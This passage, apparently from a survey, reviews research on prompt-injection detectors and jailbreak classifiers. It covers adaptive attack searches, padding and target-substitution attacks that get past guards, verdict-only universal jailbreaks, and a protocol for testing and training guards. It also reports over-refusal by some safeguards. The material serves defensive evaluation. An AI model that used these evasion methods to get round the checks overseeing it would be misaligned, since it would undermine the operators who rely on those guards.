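The judge had flagged about 61 of the inputs without the note, so adding it let roughly half of those through. With the same note, both encoders flagged far more inputs, and neither missed anything it had previously caught. This is some of the most direct evidence that a narrow classifier resists hijacking. The results also suggest that small general models are easier to command than the large ones Li and colleagues tested, which rarely followed direct instructions.

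How much the encoders' improvement matters depends on their thresholds. Biswas had set Prompt Guard 2 to flag anything scoring 0.004 or more, so a small rise in score could have produced the improvement. Its mean score rose substantially, from 0.029 to 0.353, but many of these inputs would presumably still pass at a threshold of 0.5. At their low thresholds, Prompt Guard 2 also flagged 14.5% of harmless documents and Protect AI's detector flagged 39.7%. Biswas did not test the opposite note, claiming that the content was malicious, so the judge may have been misled by a false claim rather than obeying an order.

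### From an open guard to a closed one

If the company uses a guard that nobody can download, an attacker might practise on an open one instead. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores often don't make a detector harder to evade. In support, it cites a 2025 catalogue of guardrail evasions compiled by Hackett and colleagues at Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard.

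In one experiment, altered images that fooled one guard rarely fooled others. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes images altered to make a guard flag harmless content, which a competitor might use to disrupt a rival's service. The images worked 75.6 to 85.9% of the time on the guard they were built for, but only 0.7 to 3.7% of the time on the other guards. The paper attributes the gap to the guards' different vision encoders, since an alteration tuned to one encoder's internal values has little effect on another. These attacks cause false alarms, so the result doesn't directly show how often attacks that get malicious content past one guard would also work on others.

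Attacks in ordinary words probably transfer better, because they depend on how a request reads rather than on one network's internal values. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs that different models share weak spots. They attacked seven browser agents on the same 1,024 tasks, revising the injections separately for each agent, and succeeded against all seven on 284 tasks. If the agents' weaknesses were unrelated, multiplying the attacks' success rates against each agent would predict about 127 such tasks. The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, on about 314 tasks, including the 284 where they succeeded against every agent.

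This suggests that some tasks are easier to attack, whichever model performs them. It isn't evidence that the same text works against different models, because each agent faced its own version, and the targets were agents, not guards. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that a closed guard is safe from an attacker who has practised on an open one.

### Passing the guard and still working

For an attack that has to pass the guard and then work on the assistant, *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) writes the chance of success as

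P(success) ≈ P(the model is successfully attacked) × P(the guard accepts | attack)

The product is exact only if the second factor is the share of attacks the guard lets through among those that work on the model. Many guard tests don't measure this because they never run the attacks on a protected model. A company is more likely to have separate rates for the guard and the assistant.

Suppose the guard lets through 10% of attempts, and 5% of attempts would hijack the assistant if they reached it. If the two events are independent, the joint rate, meaning the share of attempts that do both, is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If every text that can hijack the assistant also passes the guard, the joint rate is 5%, and if none does, it is 0. For any two rates a and b, the joint rate lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and the smaller of a and b. Measuring the two rates separately, however precisely, doesn't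 determine where in that range the joint rate falls.

At 0.5% per independent attempt, an attacker who makes 500 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at 139 attempts, compared with 14 without the guard, when each attempt succeeds 5% of the time. The attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts, which helps if the company blocks senders after a few flagged messages but not much if the attacker can keep sending emails freely. If the joint rate is 5%, the guard adds no protection. These figures assume a new text for every attempt, since a guard that always gives the same verdict on the same text would keep blocking an email it had already blocked.

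Success against the guard and success against the assistant could plausibly be correlated, either negatively or positively. A blunt command may often hijack an assistant but be easy for the guard to detect, which would lower the joint success rate. A request that looks like normal office procedure may succeed against both, which would raise it.

For fixed injections, Biswas found that getting past the guard was nearly independent of hijacking the model. The injections, hidden in emails and tables, hijacked Qwen2.5 7B 41% of the time with no guard in place. Prompt Guard 2 missed about 56% of them, so if the two were independent, 23% would both pass the guard and hijack the model. The observed figure was 25%, with an interval of 19 to 31%. For Protect AI's detector, the expected figure was 28% and the observed figure was 26%. These guards were no better at stopping injections that would have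 worked than ones that would have failed.

A general model can often detect an injection that it follows while doing a task. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models web pages containing injections twice, once to classify and once while doing a user's task. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page when asked to classify it. Asking a model to check a page before acting on it could therefore stop many attacks that would otherwise succeed, although nobody had revised these injections to get past the check.

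### Searching against the guard and the assistant together

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Four of the defences were detectors: the encoder classifiers PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard, and Google's closed service Model Armor. Each detector protected an agent in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, where the attacker tried to make the agent do something such as email a stranger.

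A language model wrote the injections and revised them for up to 800 queries per scenario, using the agent's responses and the detector's score and verdict as feedback. The rates below count only attacks that both evaded the detector and got the agent to carry out the attacker's task. The agent is Gemini 2.5 Pro in all columns except the last. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template. The median excludes scenarios where the search failed.

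| Detector | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

The three encoders can't be hijacked because they can't follow instructions, but 71 to 94% of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro still got past them and worked. Many of the successful texts had no obvious sign of harm or of an attempt to override the user. A classifier that judges such a text out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of ordinary mail.

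The detectors' own contribution is the difference from the first row, and it is smaller than the headline rates might suggest. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PromptGuard stopped the search in about 5 of the 80 scenarios. With GPT-5 Mini, it made no difference to the success rate. PIGuard did the most, but the agent then completed only about half as many user tasks. Protect AI's detector cost just as much and stopped less. (Its 81% with GPT-5 Mini is higher than the rate with no detector, perhaps because Nasr and colleagues had to leave some scenarios out of its test.)

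The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a detector, so a test that used only that attack would have made every setup look perfectly secure. The adaptive search, however, succeeded in 75% of the unguarded scenarios.

The attacker in this experiment had better feedback than a stranger writing to the company would get, because the stranger can't see the detector's score or watch what the assistant does. But a stranger who knows which products the company uses can practice on a private copy. This takes little effort, since most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, though the copy may differ from the company's setup in ways that make some attacks fail.

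Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison shows that a failed search is weak evidence of security. It doesn't prove that people are better attackers, because a large group of people had many more starting points than a single search.

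The contest's raw success rates can mislead because they depend on how many variations of a working text people submitted. The contest paid for the shortest successful text, so people kept submitting variations of texts that already worked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it, though PromptGuard presumably did not help the attackers.

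Work from 2026 supports the finding that fixed tests understate the risk, though much of it tests agents without guards. Chen and colleagues took injections mostly from live websites, and these succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks when used unchanged. After up to 64 attempts with revisions, the success rates were 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 78.81 to 95.41% for the other five agents. Attacks that required the agent to change something, such as by forwarding invoices, succeeded less often, at 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but 66% at the maximum budget.

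*WARD* (2026) reports that existing guards also failed more often as attackers made more attempts, although the paper promotes its own guard.

Nasr and colleagues still describe detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The fixed attack, for example, succeeded 30% of the time with no detector and 0% with PIGuard. Much of a filter's value to the company therefore depends on how many attackers copy a known text and give up when it fails.

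### A test protocol

The company should keep the guard's version, prompt and threshold unchanged throughout each test. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), for example, runs every detector at a fixed threshold on the same evaluation set. All attacks should run in a sandbox, with invented invoices and an assistant that cannot send real mail.

1. Establish a clean baseline. Run the malicious emails through the guard without any text aimed at it, and record the detection rate. If the guard is a prompted judge, run them several times to see how often its verdicts change. Then give the same emails to the assistant with no guard, to find out how many injections work at all.

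2. Run a static set of known attacks, placed inside full emails. Biswas found that Protect AI's detector gave one group of instructions a mean score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside ordinary documents, so a test on bare instructions would have been far too optimistic. Some of the emails should be new, because public test sets may overlap with a guard's training data; Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

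3. Run a transferred set, built without access to the company's guard. Part of it should come from a general assistant that is hard to attack and part from an open guard. Include an unoptimised paraphrase of each email, and calculate the bypass rate only on emails that the guard flagged in step 1.

4. Run an adaptive search against the guard and the assistant together. State what the attacker can see, which model writes the attacks, how many queries each email gets and how many times the search starts afresh. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) specifies an attacker who knows the defence's policy, which is a sensible assumption here too. The search should not just reuse whatever worked best on the unguarded assistant, because, as *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* notes, adding a guard can change which attacks are most effective. Guards trained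 on earlier attacks need this step as well, since a search got past the trained version of Shieldstral. Report success at several budgets, such as 1, 25, 150 and 800 queries, have people try some of the emails by hand, and check the successes manually, because a search can learn to raise an automatic score without achieving the attack.

5. Run benign controls at the same threshold. Chen and colleagues pair every attacked page with a copy of the same page that has no injection, so a detector can't do well merely by recognising the topic or style. The choice of controls can change the result completely: GPT-6 Astra raised no false alarms on the harmless tool results used by Li and colleagues, but flagged 13.82 to 15.10% of these clean web pages. The company should use its own invoices, newsletters and quoted conversations, including some that discuss prompt injection. It should also count how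 many normal tasks the assistant completes with and without the guard.

6. Give an interval for every rate, and treat the email as the unit. If the search makes 150 attempts on each of 80 emails, there are 80 independent results at most, not 12,000. PIGuard's 71% on 80 scenarios has a Wilson interval of 60 to 80%. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of malicious emails get through, the company would need about 380 of them without a single success, and the claim would hold only for that kind of attacker and that budget.

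## Training the guard to resist attack

When a search finds emails that get past the guard, the developer can train the guard on them, but must first decide what score each email should have received. Poorly chosen scores can block one kind of attack while making another possible.

### Boundary tokens

Marking untrusted text with tokens that nobody can type comes from work on the models that guards protect. In *StruQ* (2024), a program keeps the developer's prompt and the outside data apart and passes both to the model in a fixed format. The researchers train a base model on that format to follow instructions in the prompt and ignore those in the data.

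*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the reserved markers but changes the training. A program takes an existing example, containing an instruction and some data, and adds an unrelated request to the data. The model then learns to prefer an answer to the developer's instruction over an answer to the added request. In about 10% of the altered examples, the addition also imitates the end of one task and the start of another, much like a target substitution attack on a guard. The examples need no human labelling.

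In both systems, a filter deletes the reserved tokens from incoming data. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign reduced the success rates of handwritten attacks and a standard automated search to about zero. The paper also presents a new attack that breaks defences of this type.

Kanwat adapted the idea to Shieldstral. A program tokenises the content separately, so that any control marker typed in it becomes ordinary text, and puts two reserved tokens around the result. The program deletes nothing, which suits a filter because any deleted text might be something the guard should classify. The two reserved tokens did not appear in Shieldstral's pretraining data, so they do not help without further training.

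The training has to change more than the tokens do. An assistant should ignore an instruction it finds in an email, but a guard has to consider the whole email, including anything an attacker added, because the assistant will receive all of it.

### The training target

Kanwat's solution is to train the guard to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. Let f₀(x) be the score that the original guard, with its weights frozen, gives to a text x. For content c with segments s, the score to aim for is

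target(c) = max( f₀(c), max over segments f₀(s) )

In an attacked example, the segments are the original request and the harmless text that the attacker wants the guard to grade instead. Suppose the original guard scores the request 0.98, the harmless text 0.01 and the whole text 0.02. The training target is the largest of the three scores, 0.98.

The guard in training starts as a copy of the original, so it gives this text a score of 0.02. For a target t and a score p, the training loss is −[t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)], which is about 3.83 at a score of 0.02 and 0.10 at a score of 0.98. The slope of the loss with respect to z, the number the guard converts into the score, is p − t. Here that is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so this example pushes the score up strongly. For a clean email, the target is the original guard's score, so the slope is about zero at the start, and the email mainly keeps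 the guard's ordinary verdicts from changing.

Including f₀(c) accounts for harm that appears only when fragments are combined. If two fragments score 0.10 and 0.15 separately but 0.90 together, the target is 0.90. This works only when the original guard scores the combination as harmful, and Kanwat did not test attacks that split a request this way.

Applying the formula requires knowing where each segment begins and ends, but not which one came from the attacker. These boundaries are known during training because a program generates the attacks. Once trained, the guard reads the whole text in one pass and doesn't need the boundaries marked.

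The training set had one clean copy and two altered copies of each of 5,000 texts, plus 1,250 harmless forms, chat logs and similar structured texts. Training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card, so cost shouldn't stop a company from training a small open guard this way.

### Results on new attacks

Kanwat tested the trained guard on types of forgery left out of training, with new substitute texts and new forged questions. The last column of the table covers a different attack, in which harmless text comes first, followed by a forged task and then harmful text.

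| Version of Shieldstral | Bypass rate | Harmless structured text flagged | Later harmful text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Untrained boundary tokens | 76.8% | 6.8% | 100% |
| Pattern detector with original guard | 23.2% | 58.6% | 100% |
| Splitting the text at run time | 23.4% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Trained on the maximum | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Trained on the maximum, with boundary tokens | 0.9% | 5.8% | 100% |
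| Trained on the original text's score | 2.1% | 5.2% | 0.8% |

The range for the guard trained on the maximum covers two training runs. Splitting at run time divides each incoming text wherever a program recognises a label, then applies the same formula. It raises far fewer false alarms than the pattern detector, but it relies on the same list of labels and misses about as many attacks. The trained guard coped with label formats that were not in its training data. After this training, boundary tokens changed the bypass rate by less than a percentage point.

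The low figures come from a narrow test. Every attack placed the forged task after the request, and Kanwat added the new substitutes after seeing a first round of test results. Training did not help the guard catch harmful texts that it misses without an attack, because the training targets come from the original guard. Shieldstral detected 47.1% of harmful texts before training and 46.4 to 46.7% after. Together with the bypass rates, these detection rates imply that about 88% of harmful texts would get past the original guard under attack and about 54% would get past the trained one, which would miss nearly all of those even without an attack.

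The training lowered Shieldstral's AUC slightly, from 0.810 to about 0.80, though the sample was too small to rule out a somewhat larger drop. On Llama Guard 3, the same training cut the bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5% in an easier test that reused the same substitute texts. But Llama Guard 3 then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that contained a harmless forged task, up from 2.4%. On Shieldstral, that rate rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, and Kanwat does not know why the two guards differ. A company whose mail is full of quoted forms should measure this false-positive rate on its own guard before deploying the trained version.

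### Harmful text placed later

A simpler approach would set the target to the original guard's score for the original text alone. For a harmful request followed by a harmless addition, this gives the same target as the maximum, 0.98 in the example above. The two approaches differ when the original text is harmless but the addition is harmful. Suppose a delivery notice scoring 0.01 is followed by a forged task and a harmful text scoring 0.99. The maximum is 0.99, but the simpler target is 0.01. Training on that target would reward the guard for ignoring whatever follows a forged label.

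An attacker can exploit that by sending the harmless notice first and the real request later. The guard trained on the simpler target flagged only 0.8% of such texts, although its bypass rate on the usual attacks, 2.1%, was nearly as low as that of the guard trained on the maximum. A developer who tested only the usual attacks would probably not notice that the training had created a new weakness. The guard trained on the maximum mostly avoided this weakness, flagging 95.5 to 98.7% of texts with new harmful content in the later position.

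Conventional adversarial training, which labels each example by whether the original text was harmful, had much the same blind spot, catching 8.0 to 8.6% of later harmful texts. It detected ordinary harm much better, at a rate of about 84%, but its false positive rate was 12.6 to 14.9%, compared with about 5% for training on the maximum. Kanwat attributes the better detection to learning from correct answers instead of the original guard's scores. A developer could perhaps get both benefits by labelling an example as harmful whenever any part of it is harmful, but Kanwat's comparison did not include that version.

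### A search against the trained guard

The results above come from attacks that Kanwat fixed in advance. Kanwat also ran an automated search on 50 harmful texts, in which the attacker could query the trained guard up to 300 times per text and see its score. The search got 47 of the 50 past the guard (95% interval 84 to 98%). With boundary tokens added, it got 34 past (54 to 79%). The tokens clearly helped only in this test, which used just one training run of each version.

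Trying every type of attack in the benchmark, without using the score as a guide, got 4 of the 50 past either version. Feedback probably explains much of the difference, though the guided search also had more harmless text to draw on. Most of the guided search's successes used arrangements that made up less than 2% of the attacked training examples, so more varied training might stop some of them, but the attacker could then search again.

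For 26 of the 47 texts, adding harmless text with no forged task was enough to get past the trained guard. The guard wasn't grading a substitute task in those cases, so its remaining weakness is partly to ordinary evasion. The first harmless addition tried, chosen without seeing any scores, got 3 of the 50 texts past the trained guard and 14 past the original. The search raised these counts to 26 and 35. Training clearly made the guard less sensitive to padding, but an attacker who could see the score was able to undo most of that improvement.

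An attacker with the guard's weights did even better, succeeding on all 20 texts tried. The attack searched using gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect the score. Nasr and colleagues found a similar pattern in other published defences, which did well against fixed attacks but badly against adaptive ones.

Kanwat has published a version of the trained guard, so anyone can practise attacking it. A company could train its own version and keep it private, but attacks developed on the public one might still work against it. Kanwat did not measure how often attacks transfer in this way.

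### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that a trained guard can resist attack comes from Anthropic. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude, the company's assistant, against jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the training method. The developer writes a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to generate examples, and programs then translate and rephrase these and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. One guard trained on the examples reads the user's prompt, and another reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

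Anthropic built the first of these guards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same general assistant the guards protected, and the input guard reads a description of its task along with the content. The guards are therefore less narrow than the word "classifier" suggests. Their robustness came from training a capable general model extensively on one subject.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was designed and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

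But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much to deploy. The paper's much better figures for refusals and computing costs come from a later version, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained on rules about chemical weapons. That version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The participants did not attack this version, but in an automated test it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Quoting the 3,000 hours alongside the 0.38-point increase therefore makes it look as if both results came from one system.

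The automated test also comes close to directly comparing prompted judges with trained guards. Sharma and colleagues prompted the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a guard in three ways, one of which included 32 worked examples. The trained guards, although smaller, blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less than all three prompted versions. This is decent evidence that training on the right task helps, although the attacks did not adapt to any of the guards and the developer ran the test. Larger guards and those trained on more data were also more robust.

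Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same main title as the paper, describes a public challenge that February. In one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have responded to new attacks.

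### The 2026 successor

In the original design, one guard judged prompts and another judged answers, so an attacker could have Claude disguise its answer so that only someone who had read the prompt would understand it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two guards with one that reads both sides of the conversation, then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

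Their final system first uses a probe to calculate a weighted sum of the internal values that Claude already produces while writing. The probe takes almost no extra computation, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their outputs as z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(guard). For example, if the probe gives 2 and the guard gives −1, z is 0.65 and the score is about 0.66. The combination works well because the probe and the guard tend to make different mistakes.

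Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it elicits answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table shows compute relative to the older design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
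| One guard for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Against the older design, they had found four that got the system to answer every question. By their own estimates, these took an average of 27 hours each.

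The final system's lower rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The result is consistent with an improvement in robustness but doesn't establish its size. The saving in computation is much clearer, since Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% for one of its models.

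Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the older design in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a trial alongside normal operation.

Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who does the testing. Participants in the reward programme found none against the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort. More recently, Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, but acknowledged that many users found its safeguards too broad.

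### A break that needed only verdicts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later built an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the attack used only the guard's verdicts, without its scores or weights, and started without existing jailbreaks. Finding jailbreaks from verdicts alone had looked nearly hopeless, so hiding a guard's scores now seems to offer less protection than it did.

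The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330, according to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. On harmful questions not used in the search, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and further prompting raised it to 68%. AISI does not say which version of the classifiers it attacked.

The $330 does not include months of development, and AISI says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with help. The accounts were also exempt from suspension. Ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after so many flagged queries, so AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one. The attack also beat the input guard for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added specific countermeasures.

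Safeguards can still become harder to break, even if they remain breakable. Computer Weekly reports that AISI found a way past every system it tested, but that its testers went from needing minutes to find a universal jailbreak to needing several hours over successive models.

### Why the results look so different

Kanwat's search defeated a trained guard on nearly every text within 300 queries, while people spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's guards and rarely succeeded. Part of the difference is that Kanwat's attacker could see the guard's score after every query. Anthropic's participants had coarser feedback, such as whether the system had blocked a prompt and whether an answer was detailed enough to count. The guards also differ in size, training data and developer effort, so the comparison can't show how much each factor matters.

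The two tests also define success differently. Kanwat counted every harmful text that passed, while Anthropic was mainly looking for one method that worked on a whole set of questions. Willison was disappointed by that goal in 2025 and argued that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The prototype test produced many such partial jailbreaks. The easiest of its ten questions got a sufficiently detailed answer in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four, though Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers exploited the grading and were less useful than their scores implied.

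Anthropic's standard makes sense for its purpose, because someone trying to build a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions. But the company with the delivery notice can lose its invoices to one email, so the number of individual texts that get past its guard is the more relevant measure.

Its guard must also make a harder distinction. Detailed questions about weapons are rare in ordinary conversations, so Anthropic can block them aggressively while refusing very little traffic. Requests for invoices arrive every day, and a malicious one may differ from a genuine one only in who sent it.

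Anthropic can also check the model's output. On a sample of the prototype testers' prompts, 14% succeeded against Claude without the guards, 2% with the input guard and 0.5% with both input and output guards. A filter that reads only incoming email lacks that second check. It also can't use a probe like Anthropic's unless the company runs the assistant itself and can read its internal values.

Disguising a request can also make the protected model perform worse. Two methods that evaded the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. That loss matters to someone who needs correct chemistry. Forwarding a file is much easier, and an assistant might manage it even when the request is clumsily disguised, so the company should not count on a similar drop in performance to protect it.

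## Setting the threshold and limiting the damage of a wrong verdict

A company has to choose the score at which its guard blocks an email and decide what the assistant may do with the mail that gets through. Both choices depend on how often the guard errs on the company's own mail. Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to that error rate, because a narrow guard tends to work much less well on texts unlike its training data.

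### Public prompts and new prompts

Young tested ten open generative guards on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary questions. Young wrote the other 145, many of which present a harmful request as business or research. Each guard received each prompt once, and a program sorted its reply into "refuse", "allow" or neither.

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The other guards with separate figures for the two sets also did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 45.6 percentage points.

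The two sets had very different shares of harmless prompts, though. Going by the study's totals, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that clears nearly everything will therefore have much lower accuracy on the new set, even if it detects the same share of harmful prompts in both. The accuracy figures are detailed enough to calculate these detection rates to within a few percentage points.

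| Guard | Reported fall in accuracy | Harmful public prompts flagged | Harmful new prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's fall is real and large. Llama Guard 3's 26-point fall seems to come entirely from the mix of prompts, since the model flagged about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set.

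Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public test prompts, a problem known as contamination. This is plausible, because many of those prompts had been circulating since 2022 or 2023. But the new prompts were also harder. The ten guards' verdicts on requests with a business framing were wrong 96.8% of the time. Some new prompts may also fall outside the guards' policies. In one, a bereaved customer asks for a refund after the deadline, which might break a shop's rules but is not the kind of harm these guards were trained to detect. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts written in the style of the public ones, since a large drop in accuracy on those would be hard to explain by difficulty or policy.

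Liu (2026) came close to such a test in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, using PIGuard, one of the encoders that Nasr and colleagues attacked. PIGuard's training data included many full inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and code. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard detected 97.9% of BIPIA's injections overall and 95.1% of those whose attack text was not in its training data, so having seen the exact attacks made little difference.

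PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu put all 62 into the product names in a simulated shop's records. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the records with a familiar attack and 55.8% of those with an unfamiliar one. The comparison is rough because there were only nine unfamiliar attacks, but it suggests that detection depends more on whether a guard was trained on similar kinds of input than on whether it has seen the attack before. If so, a benchmark can overstate a guard's performance even if it shares no attacks with the training data, as long as the inputs look similar, and a company needs to test a guard on emails that resemble its own.

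### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Guards can also raise false alarms by flagging harmless text. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced the standard test for this, NotInject, which contains 339 harmless sentences. Each sentence includes one, two or three words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore". GPT-4o mini wrote the sentences, and people checked them.

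The first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the sentences, and Protect AI's detector flagged 43%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one sentence, but it detected just 28% of the attacks in the study's other tests.

Li and Liu also trained their own guard, InjecGuard, to avoid the problem. They gave an early version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a shortcut it had learned. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained the guard from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and detection rose from 76.0% to 77.4%.

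Recent results on NotInject depend heavily on what the guard looks for. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7% of the sentences with three trigger words, Qwen3Guard 3.5% and Granite Guardian 10.6%. These guards look for harmful content, so words typical of injections affect them less. Biswas tested injection detectors with each threshold set to flag 1% of a set of ordinary prompts. Protect AI's detector flagged 46.0% of NotInject, the larger Prompt Guard 2 19.2% and the smaller one 13.0%. A prompted judge built on Qwen2.5 7B flagged 2.9%, so the general model did clearly better on this test.

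*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding a single trigger word to a harmless text raised refusal rates by 40 to 50%, both in guards and in models trained to resist injection. Comparable words not typical of attacks had no such effect.

Training on harmless texts that resemble injections reduces false alarms, but perhaps only on similar texts. In *PIDS-Bench*, such training removed nearly all false alarms on the benchmark's hand-picked examples but left many on security-related prompts from public sources. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of those public prompts.

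InjecGuard has the same limitation. Liu found that it gives the same scores as PIGuard, which flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo. PIGuard gave one of these, a message confirming a password change, a score of 1.00.

Liu obtained tool results that were certain to be harmless by replaying the tool calls that solve each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. A task counted as blocked if the guard flagged any of the task's tool results. The table gives false alarms at each guard's default threshold and detection rates at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts in that test. Horizon-Labs is a 308-million-parameter classifier trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. The two judges also saw the user's request.

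| Guard | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks detected, AgentDojo | Attacks detected, τ-bench | Attacks detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
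| Judge, Qwen2.5 7B | not given | not given | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge, Llama 3.1 8B | not given | not given | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

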